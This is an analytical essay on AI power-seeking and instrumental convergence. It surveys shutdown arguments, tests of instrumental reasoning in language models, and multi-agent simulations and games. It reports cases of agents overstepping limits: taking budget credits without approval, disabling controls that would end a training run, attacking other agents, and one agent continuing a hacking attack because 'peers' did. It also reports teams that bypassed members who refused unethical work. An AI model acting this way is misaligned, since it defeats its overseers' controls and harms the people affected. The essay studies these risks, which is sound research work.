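The result also relies on rewards never being negative. If the agent received a negative reward at every step it stayed active, shutting down would end the losses. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the agent learning a goal at all and every compatible goal being equally likely.

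*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the last of these, because training also shapes what an agent does in situations it hasn't met. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either. Thorstad argues that an agent could similarly infer from related cases that it should comply with a request to shut down.

CoinRun shows that agents can generalize badly. In the paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad replies that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that the range of likely errors narrows as systems train on more varied data. This is plausible for situations that training covers well. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because Thorstad accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests and that more would improve safety.

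Turner has since rejected arguments of this kind. A footnote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes both of Turner's power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit the network's training examples give wrong answers to other sums. If we predicted the result by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks learn to add. To predict what training produces, we would need to know how much of the space of possible network settings leads to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions.

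The theorems still hold, but this objection invalidates the inference from "most goals" to "most trained networks", for both Krakovna and Kramar's result and Turner's own.

Another problem is that a trained network may not pursue reward, as Turner warns. In the training algorithms Turner discusses, reward roughly determines how strongly each action changes the network. An agent that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about tidy rooms instead, or acquire a habit of picking things up. So to show that most reward settings would lead to power-seeking, Turner and Tadepalli must also assume that different rewards would train correspondingly different goals into the agent. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

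Turner's essay argues against the idea that ordinary language-model training will produce a schemer by default. Turner still worries about people who deliberately turn models into agents and give them large projects. When a reader asked about training a model for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue goals in a wide variety of circumstances, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

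### How strong the tendency is in current models

If training means we can't predict behaviour by counting goals, we have to measure the behaviour directly. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether more optimization makes a model more inclined towards instrumental goals. They gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 of the many intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers released. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. Another language model judged whether each response contained this kind of reasoning.

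The model first learned to imitate example answers, after which its rate of instrumental reasoning was 25 percent. It then learned to produce answers that people or other models prefer, and the rate rose to 38 percent. During reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the rate peaked at 46 percent at step 200, then fell to 12 percent in the final version. A larger model in the same family also ended lower, at 22 percent compared with 36 percent after the imitation stage.

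These results are weak evidence against a simple rule that more optimization produces more power-seeking, because the scenarios measured only what the model wrote, and it had no power to gain. The exact height of the peak is also unreliable, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average and 55 percent at the peak. Finally, the training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, and a model can become much better at those without becoming more goal-directed in anything else.

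*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the behavior of ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to preserve a training run that is about to end because of cost limits, and the shortcut is to disable the controls that would end it. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

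The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models each took it about 17 percent of the time and accounted for two thirds of the cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 percent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. These agents are capable but have a weak tendency to take the shortcut. When the official route was open, they finished the task in almost 99 percent of valid runs, usually without the shortcut.

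The differences between versions of the tasks help explain why the agents took the shortcut. In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents used it in 4 runs out of 210. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in about 8 percent of runs if it helped with the task, but in only about 0.5 percent if it didn't. The agents evidently responded to whether the shortcut was useful, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. However, they rarely sought extra resources or continued operation when the task didn't require them.

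The traces support this reading. In 74 of the 83 cases where a review confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task, the agent had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents facing a blocked route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

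The tests were short and each agent worked alone, so the rates may not carry over to a shared environment, where blocked routes are likely to be more common. If a million agents draw on the same chips and budgets, many requests for more capacity will fail because none is left. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut 2 percent of the time when capacity is plentiful might do so much more often when the official procedure stops working.

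## Adding up slight tendencies: independent agents, copies and imitators

If each agent in a large population slightly favours taking a resource, and the agents decide independently, the population as a whole will reliably favour taking it. Suppose each of 10,000 agents takes a spare server with a probability of 0.51 and otherwise leaves it. On average, takers outnumber leavers by 200, with a standard deviation of about 100. Takers are therefore in the majority about 98 percent of the time, even though each agent is almost as likely to leave a server as to take one.

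When the tendency is weaker, it takes a larger population to make a majority of takers likely. The average surplus of takers over non-takers grows in proportion to the number of agents, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If each agent independently takes a server with a probability of 0.501, a majority of takers is 98 percent likely in a population of a million.

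Now suppose that something influences all the agents at once, such as the wording of their shared instructions. On each occasion it moves every agent's probability of taking a server up or down by the same amount. The probability still averages 0.51, but it varies between occasions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between any two agents' choices is then only 0.01, too small to notice by watching the two of them. The surplus still averages 200, but its standard deviation is now about 1,000, and takers are in the majority only about 58 percent of the time.

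Correlation makes it less certain that most agents will take a server, but it can make shortages more likely. With 5,500 spare servers, the independent agents would practically never run out, because the number of takers nearly always stays between 5,000 and 5,200. The correlated agents would run out about one time in five.

Adding more agents provides little extra evidence when they are correlated. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much evidence a group of equally correlated AI agents provides. In its simplest form, the formula equates n agents with n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 agents provide as much evidence as about 99 independent ones, and no number of agents provides more than 100 would.

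The outcome depends on how agents are correlated as well as how strongly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) models shared errors by assuming that agents occasionally all do the same thing and otherwise act independently. If our 10,000 agents share a single draw one time in a hundred, the correlation is again 0.01 and the standard deviation is again about 1,000, but almost all the variation comes from the rare occasions when the agents all do the same thing. Takers are therefore in the majority 97 percent of the time, and the 5,500 servers run out only about one time in 200.

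### One goal or many

The same arithmetic applies to goals. In the Pac-Man example, a maximizer survives under four of the six arrangements of its goal. If 10,000 players each drew an arrangement at random, about 6,667 of them would survive, give or take a hundred. If developers instead trained one player with a randomly drawn goal and made 10,000 copies of it, there would be a two-thirds chance that all the copies survived and a one-third chance that they all died. The expected number of survivors is the same, but "most goals favour survival" no longer implies that most players will survive.

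Using a few different models helps only a little. With four independently trained players and 2,500 copies of each, survivors are in the majority 59 percent of the time, exactly half the population 30 percent of the time, and in the minority 11 percent of the time.

Copies of a weak optimizer share a goal, but each can add its own noise. Over thousands of copies, the noise averages out and the shared tendency remains. If we knew that a model took a server 51 percent of the time, and its copies made their random choices separately, we could be 98 percent sure that most of 10,000 copies would take one. Usually we don't know whether the figure is 51 or 49 percent, and finding out would require thousands of trials. The majority of a large population of copies can therefore reliably make the same choice, even if nobody knew in advance which choice it would be.

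Language models' errors follow this pattern of shared tendencies and separate noise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. Across questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Subtracting the average answer to each question left a correlation close to zero.

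Using different models reduces the dependence without removing it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents both broke the requirements of a task. Their failures were most weakly linked when the agents used models from different companies and worked separately, but even then the odds that one would fail were about 18 times higher if the other had failed. With two copies of the same model working in sequence, the odds were 784 times higher, though part of this may be because the second agent received the first one's faulty work.

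Some of this dependence comes from the situations the agents face rather than from the models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) finds that copies of one model often fail together, mostly because some cases are hard for every model. Similarly, a shortage of servers would put all the agents in the same position at once, whoever had trained them. However, these three papers measure mistakes, and agents that make the same mistakes may have different goals.

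### Agents that follow the majority

So far, the agents haven't influenced one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do. In each population, 50 agents running on the same language model chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked it to choose one to support. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous answer. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

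Almost all the results fitted one formula. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

½ × (1 + tanh[conformity × (lead + bias)])

The lead is the first opinion's share of the population minus the second's, so it runs from −1 to 1. The bias is the model's own leaning, and the conformity strength measures how sharply the agent responds to the lead and the bias. The formula is equivalent to the one for noisy choice between two options, with an option's popularity adding to its appeal.

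Suppose that each agent picks the first option 51 percent of the time when the others are evenly split. With a conformity strength of 0.5, a large population settles with about 52 percent choosing that option, which is close to the sum of its members' tendencies. With a conformity strength of 1.5, it settles at either 93 percent or 7.5 percent. It usually reaches the higher figure if more than 48 percent of the agents choose the option at the start, and the lower figure otherwise. A population can have two levels at which it settles only if the conformity strength is above 1 and the bias is small enough.

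De Marzo and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour. They ran 25 simulations from each of seven starting points with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Given a choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", populations that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 70 percent started with the second opinion, some runs ended on each side, and when 90 percent did, virtually every run stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma runs always ended on the side of renewable energy. Runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, always returned to the same side on the gender question too.

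De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a population of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side it doesn't favour for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They tested these predictions on 20 pairs per model by starting populations with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the population would stay there and for which it would return to the favoured side.

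Temporarily adding agents that never change their opinion can have a lasting effect. On the gender question, 35 of them tipped the 50 ordinary agents, which stayed on the new side after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some cases, unchanging agents numbering less than 10 percent of the population were enough to tip it. Larger groups are probably no safer. In tests of three models with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the models' own bias tended to weaken.

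This is good evidence that we can't always predict a population by adding up its members' tendencies, since identical agents ended up on opposite sides depending on where they started. It is much weaker evidence about power. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it goes against its model's own leaning, and the opinions they list include ones about pizza and pasta. Agents can state an opinion without giving anything up or leaving less for others. When they take servers, fewer remain for the rest, which could discourage imitation. The agents also saw almost nothing in their prompt except what the others thought, which probably encouraged them to conform.

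But agents sometimes cite their peers when they break rules. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If forbidden shortcuts spread this way, the rate at which isolated agents take them could greatly underestimate the rate in a population. Later experiments, in which language models compete for limited capacity, come closer to testing this.

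### A town where agents can take each other's money

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community in which resources do run out. In the main experiments, 25 residents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, lived in a town with three factories. Each resident needed about one unit of money a day to stay alive and started with enough for roughly a week. Residents could work, explore, send messages, give money away, pay to bring in a new resident or try to take over another factory. They could also attack each other, and richer attackers were more likely to succeed. A successful attack eliminated the victim and gave all its money to the attacker.

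A short instruction told the residents either to value power and control over resources, people and outcomes, or to reject power. The researchers did the same for nine other values, including benevolence, and ran each condition three times. The population stayed low when all the residents valued power and quickly collapsed when they all rejected benevolence.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of residents that received an instruction, using towns that started with 15 residents. Cooperation and communication changed little when a quarter of the residents or fewer valued power, but much more when over 70 percent did. The town's population dropped sharply as the share rose from half to three quarters, though the exact threshold is uncertain because there were only three runs at each level. A few power-seekers evidently did less harm than they would have if harm were proportional to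 their number.

Another model, GPT-5, counted several kinds of behaviour in the logs. It counted an action as power-seeking if it aimed at control or resources beyond what the agent needed for short-term survival, and as self-preservation if it aimed to avoid an imminent loss such as starvation. The distinction is useful because an agent that acts only to survive may stop gathering resources once it has enough. But it is hard to apply. In one published example of self-preservation, a resident plans an attack both to survive and to increase its strength.

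The instruction to value power produced the largest increases in power-seeking and betrayal. It also correlated with more cooperation (0.67 across runs). GPT-5 counted alliances and proposals for joint attacks as cooperation, so a population can score higher on both cooperation and power-seeking when its members join forces against someone.

The town also failed to thrive when residents rejected power. Judging by the logs, residents became so opposed to hierarchy that they had little incentive to expand, and the population continued to decline. When half the residents rejected power, the gap between the town's stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse shrank from 19.0 residents to 11.2. Some of the growth a community needs may look much like power-seeking.

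The experiment is weak evidence about what agents want. Zhang and colleagues write that they didn't use explicit role-play, but their prompt told each agent, in capitals and with three exclamation marks, to stay fully in its assigned character. It also told every agent that having more money would make its attacks more likely to succeed. An agent that attacks its neighbour under these instructions may only be playing its part. The results are more useful for showing what happens to everyone if a certain share of a population behaves as though it values power.

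### Teams that work around objections

In the studies so far, the agents mostly had the same role. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked at teams with a division of labour. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team running on the same model in 12 tasks where business success conflicted with ethics. In ten of these, the agents acted as consultants who emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, they wrote software, for example to recommend news articles when false ones attracted more views. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

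One client was a bank that wanted to make more money from loans. Its most profitable customers included poor households that kept refinancing their debts. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances instead. A team of copies proposed to find customers in low-income areas and keep them borrowing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

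Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model graded the proposals using a rubric based on Claude's published principles. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found a smaller but substantial gap, with averages of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

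Part of the explanation is that when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose that each of five agents would refuse a request 80 percent of the time, and that the work goes ahead unless all five refuse. If they decide independently, the team refuses only about 33 percent of the time. If they are copies that always agree, it refuses 80 percent of the time. So when agents decide independently, a strong tendency to refuse in each agent can become a weak one in the team.

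But refusals account for only about 22 percent of the gap. When Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Judging by the transcripts, dividing the work also seems to have contributed to the gap. Agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did it without considering ethics, whereas a single agent had to think about the whole problem. Dividing the work could presumably also keep agents from noticing opportunities to gain power that they would otherwise have taken, but the study didn't test this.

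The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the news task, both single agents and teams behaved better, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

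All the agents in a team worked for the same client, and none gained at another's expense. Shen and colleagues left out systems in which agents compete for resources because cooperative teams are more common in practice. Their results therefore cover how a team pursues an assigned goal, but not how agents behave when one can gain control only if another loses it.

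## Power in games between agents with opposed goals

The single-agent measure of POWER treats everything around the agent as fixed. But *OpenSpiel* (2019), a guide to a software library for games research, points out that an agent can't maximize its return in isolation, because the return also depends on every other player's policy.

Crowding is a simple example. Suppose an agent can enter a large room with three places or a small room with one, and values each place at a random number between 0 and 1. On its own, it does better in the large room three times in four. Its best option there is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 in the small room. Now suppose that each place holds one agent, that an agent without a place gets nothing, and that ten agents enter the large room. If chance decides who gets the places, each agent has a 30 percent chance of getting one. Its expected value is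 then at most 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, less than half of what it could expect alone in the small room. The small room is now the better choice for more than three quarters of goals.

If all ten agents avoided the large room for this reason, it would be empty and attractive again. We therefore need to find a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn, for a payoff of 6, or a seafront road, for a payoff of 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the seafront road. The autobahn is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3.

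If congestion on the autobahn lowered each car's payoff by 5 instead, there would be three equilibria. In the first, the first car takes the autobahn and gets 6 while the second takes the seafront and gets 2. In the second, they swap roads. In the third, each car takes the autobahn with probability 6/7 and gets about 1.7 on average. The roads and the goals are the same in all three, so how well the first car can do depends on how the second one behaves.

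### POWER when others are acting too

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, deal with this by defining a player's POWER relative to the other players' strategies. They use a *Bayesian game*, in which chance first gives each player a type, which here represents its goal. Players know how likely each combination of types is, but each sees only its own. They then act simultaneously, and each gets a reward that depends on its type and on everyone's actions. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have, possibly at random. The POWER of player i is

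POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

The symbol σ stands for all players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's. The function f gives the reward player i can expect from action aᵢ when its type is tᵢ, averaged over the other players' possible types and actions. For each type, the player chooses the action with the highest f, and E averages these maximum rewards over the player's types. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula because POWER measures how well the player could do, whatever strategy it actually follows.

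Stavrianos and Turner illustrate this with a team project. You have the most POWER over the result if your teammates do whatever you want, and the least if they sabotage you. Usually they have their own goals, and your POWER is somewhere in between.

Turner first thought of power as what a player could secure even if everyone else did their best to stop it. Each of the deferential friends ordering a pizza has full POWER over the toppings under the definition that Stavrianos and Turner adopted, but would have very little under Turner's first idea, because the others could overrule them.

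Neither definition captures the advantage of committing first. In the version with heavy congestion, a driver who could visibly commit to the autobahn would get 6, because the other driver would then do better on the seafront. Turner gives the example of Chicken, where one driver can bully the other into swerving by credibly threatening to tear off their own steering wheel. Turner regards this as a kind of power but left it out of scope.

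### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares what each player could expect with what it does expect. A player's POWER is its expected reward if it always chooses the best action for its type, so its actual expected reward can't be higher. If we call the difference its missed gain, then

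POWER = expected reward + missed gain

We can add this up over all the players. Their rewards total c whatever their types and actions, so their expected rewards also total c, and

total POWER = c + total missed gains

A missed gain can't be negative, so total POWER is at least c. It equals c only if every missed gain is zero, which is true exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

We can check this in a small game, matching pennies. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 1, and if they differ, Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 1. Their payoffs sum to 0 in both cases, so the constant is 0.

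| Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the equilibrium. In the second, Bob shows heads 70 percent of the time, so Alice could win 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round by always showing heads. She still tosses a fair coin, which wins nothing on average. Bob can't do better than 0 against a fair coin, so total POWER is 0.4.

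In the third row, Alice takes the opportunity. Her POWER is still 0.4, but Bob could now win every round by switching to tails, so the total rises to 1.4. Stavrianos and Turner write that the players' total POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve, but the theorem guarantees only that the total is lowest when no player can improve any further. Before then, one player's improvement can raise the total by creating an opening for another.

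The first row also shows that weak players don't always have excess POWER. Random play happens to be optimal in this game, so two players who chose completely at random would be at the equilibrium. By contrast, Stavrianos and Turner point out that in a chess game between two beginners, either could easily win by playing optimally. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each beginner has a POWER close to 1, and the total is close to 2 instead of 0.

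The theorem requires the rewards to add up to c for every combination of types, so the players' goals can't vary independently. If one player's goal changed while the others' stayed the same, the total would change too. In a two-player game, each player's goal is exactly the opposite of the other's, so anyone who knows one also knows the other. Averaging over goals, which was essential to the single-agent measure, therefore has almost no effect here.

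### What weak players leave for a stronger one

Researchers on games commonly use the total of the missed gains to track how close a learning algorithm is to equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* calls this total NashConv. In two-player constant-sum games, researchers often divide it by two and call the result exploitability. In one comparison of learning algorithms on a simplified form of poker, the lowest exploitability any run reached was about 0.2. These programs had learned to play well, but a better opponent could still have gained something against each of them.

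The agents' total POWER can greatly exceed what there is to take. Suppose ten agents want one spare server. Each can ask politely or push. Pushing carries no penalty, and the server goes at random to one of those who push, or to any of the ten if nobody does. If all of them ask politely, each has a 10 percent chance of getting the server. But any one of them could guarantee getting it by pushing, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 10, even though there is only one server. If everyone pushes, each agent's POWER falls to 0.1 and the total to 1. Each still has a 10 percent chance of getting the server, but none can now guarantee it.

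Weak optimizers fall between these extremes. If each of the ten pushes 10 percent of the time, total POWER is about 6.5, and if each pushes half the time, it is about 2. In a larger population, a much weaker tendency to push has the same effect. With a million agents competing for the server, total POWER is a million if nobody pushes but only 20 if each agent independently pushes 5 percent of the time. A perfect optimizer that joined them would get the server only about 20 times in a million, because some of the weak agents would almost always be pushing too.

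This protection disappears if the weak agents are copies that share their random numbers, because they then all hold back at the same time. This happens 95 percent of the time, and whenever it does, a stronger agent could take the server.

A stronger agent can also profit from many weak ones by playing against them separately. Suppose it plays one round of matching pennies against each of a million agents that show heads 51 percent of the time. If it always shows heads, it wins 0.02 per round on average, or about 20,000 in total, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Each weak agent loses too little on average to notice. If the agents are copies, the stronger one can discover their bias in the early rounds and use it against the rest.

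Bargaining over a price is close to constant-sum in money, since the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated purchases with each other. Weaker models buying from stronger ones paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers did when both models were equally strong. Weak sellers made substantially larger concessions to strong buyers. These results support the idea that weaker agents leave gains for stronger ones, although 2 percent is a small loss for a buyer.

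In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models ran competing businesses in a simulation and exchanged emails. More capable models did not send more misaligned messages to less capable ones, and how often a model's messages were misaligned was unrelated to its rank by the profit it made alone. Agents can take advantage of each other without writing anything improper, so the messages are an incomplete test. But competition was most costly for the most capable models, which suggests that being the strongest competitor doesn't guarantee the largest gains.

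A population of improving agents also may not reach an equilibrium. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), known algorithms can find equilibria efficiently in two-player zero-sum games, but the problem is computationally hard with more players or when the game is not zero-sum. In the contest for a server, the equilibrium is easy to find because pushing is always better. In more complicated contests, even very capable agents may keep using strategies that others can exploit.

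### Is the theorem obvious?

A reader called adamShimi commented on the post that neither the definition nor the theorem seemed to add any insight, since one player's better play naturally leaves the others less room to get what they want when not everyone can win.

Turner replied that the result had been a surprise. Turner had expected total POWER to be the same whatever strategies the players used, and at first didn't believe the theorem. Turner was also pleased to have a proof that when goals conflict, one party's gain in power eventually comes at the expense of others, which people had taken for granted. The proof used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. adamShimi reread it and became a little more enthusiastic after realizing that POWER measures how well a player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, not whether the player will win.

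The objection is partly right. The proof is only a few lines long, and the equation behind it holds in any game if we replace c with the players' total expected reward. Most of the insight is in the definition, which distinguishes what agents get from what they could take.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it strange that total POWER should be higher when everyone plays worse, and suggested measuring "useful power" as each player's share of the total. Turner thought it would be misleading to replace a total that varies with one that is constant. The server example supports Turner, because each agent's share is one tenth whether everybody pushes or nobody does. Looking only at shares would miss that a single determined agent could take the server in one case and not in the other. But Kokotajlo's point is a good warning against reading high total POWER as a sign that the agents are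 doing well.

### Resources and utilities

The rewards in a game represent how much the players value the outcomes, so a fixed supply of chips, money or attention is not enough for the theorem to apply. Abram Demski warns in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* (2020) that a transfer of resources that adds up to zero is often far from zero-sum in utility.

Suppose two agents share two servers, and each needs only one to finish its job. Both succeed if each takes one, but if one agent takes both, only that agent succeeds, and the same servers complete half as many jobs. The agents would be fully opposed if each always wanted more servers, valued every additional one equally, and wasted none in competing for them. Two agents come close to this if they turn computing time into different products at a fixed rate and each wants as much of its own product as possible. Agents with limited tasks don't come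 close unless there are too few servers for all of their tasks.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, notes that agents with a common reward may still compete over a shared resource. For example, two agents working for the same company may both request the last free server because neither knows how urgent the other's job is.

Demski also shows that whether a game is constant-sum depends on the units used for each player's rewards. If we multiply all of Alice's rewards in matching pennies by 100, her preferences and the best way to play stay the same, but the players' rewards no longer add up to a constant. The link between zero missed gains and equilibrium still holds after this change. But total POWER changes with the units, so its size means little unless we have some way to compare the players' utilities.

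One way to avoid this problem is to measure power by probabilities. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) bases a person's power on how likely they would be to achieve each of many goals, given a forecast of how everyone else will behave. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody with enormous utilities can dominate the total, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out. In that paper's version, a person who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k. Someone with eight such goals has a power of 3, and doubling the number of goals adds 1.

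In a constant-sum game with three or more players, the players need not all be opposed to each other. Demski observes that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose reward cancels out the other two. A million AI agents could therefore share a goal and still be in a constant-sum game with people, if people lost exactly what the agents gained.

### Measuring how far goals conflict

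Most real conflicts fall between a constant-sum game and one in which all players get the same reward. Stavrianos hoped to show that POWER becomes scarcer as goals become less similar. That result would have covered the case that worried them most, in which an AI's goals are unrelated, but not directly opposed, to human goals.

They suspected that total POWER is at its maximum when all players have identical rewards, but a simple example shows that this isn't always true. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they choose the same server and 0 otherwise. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium, but each has a POWER of only 0.5. If both always choose the first server, each has a POWER of 1. Better coordination increases total POWER here, the opposite of what happens in a constant-sum game.

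A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), tried to measure how well the players' goals fit together. Its alignment score is the highest total reward that any single outcome offers, minus the total if every player could have its own favourite outcome at once. The score is zero if one outcome is best for every player, and negative otherwise. For the two cars in the original version, the best total is 8, because one has to take the seafront. Each would get 6 from its favourite outcome, so the score is 8 − 12 = −4.

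The post gives matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma the same score, −2, although only in the prisoner's dilemma can both players gain by cooperating. It attributes the equal scores to an arbitrary choice of rewards, which shows that the score depends on units. A very small chance of a very large reward, such as winning the lottery, can also change the score drastically. The post ends with the question of how any of this connects to the scarcity of POWER.

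Part of the connection follows from the equation used in the proof. At an equilibrium there are no missed gains, so total POWER equals the players' total reward, which can't exceed the best total available. When the score is negative, total POWER at equilibrium must therefore be lower, by at least the size of the score, than the total if every player got their preferred outcome. In matching pennies the difference is exactly the size of the score. In the earlier game with a shared pool of servers, the score is −2 and the limit on total POWER is 6, but total POWER at the equilibrium is only 2. The score can't explain the gap between 2 and 6, which comes from the agents' failure to cooperate.

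*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes a different approach, which splits any game of this kind into a part where the players' interests are aligned and a part where they are opposed. "Aligned" here means that a single function tracks every player's incentive to switch strategies. The shared pool of servers counts as fully aligned in this sense, even though the agents' incentives lead them both to a worse outcome.

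Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately. Their measure of an agent's capability is essentially a rescaled missed gain, equal to 1 if the agent responds to the others as well as possible and 0 if it responds as badly as possible. Their measure of collective alignment is 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences, and it limits how far the best available average reward can fall below the ideal one. In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the people the agents represented did better as either measure rose, though alignment mattered more. The same general pattern held in larger games.

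They also prove that slight weakness can be disastrous outside constant-sum games. However small the agents' errors, there is some game in which perfect play could give everyone their ideal outcome, but play with errors that small can leave everyone close to their worst. There may be nothing for a stronger agent to take in such a game, because nobody gains what the weak players lose, as somebody always would in a constant-sum game. Small errors do much less harm in many other games, and Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss stays small whenever slightly imperfect play remains close to an equilibrium.

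## A human and an AI sharing a small grid world

In a constant-sum game, the players' goals conflict by definition. Stavrianos was more worried about an AI whose goals are unrelated to ours. Harris and simonsdsuo simulated that case in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They placed two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, on a small grid and calculated each one's POWER for every combination of positions. When the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less.

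### Training and scoring the two agents

At each step, both agents simultaneously move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. A state is a pair of positions, so a 3 × 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent's reward function gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, so each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions.

The human learns first, finding the best policy for its own reward function while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of the natural environment. The human's policy then stays fixed while the AI finds the best response to it for the AI's own reward function. The results are averages over many pairs of reward functions.

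This order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that we would seem to be standing still. It also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because each agent in turn faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The two measures are

POWER of the human = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER of the AI = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

The notation follows the single-agent formula, with R_H(s) and R_A(s) for the human's and the AI's rewards in state s. V_H(s) is the total discounted reward the human collects from s onwards when it follows its frozen policy and the AI follows the policy it learned after the freeze. V_A(s) is the same total for the AI. E averages over the sampled pairs of reward functions. These formulas come from the researchers' appendix. Their main text mistakenly subtracts the AI's reward in the human's formula, but this wouldn't change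 the average because both rewards average 1/2.

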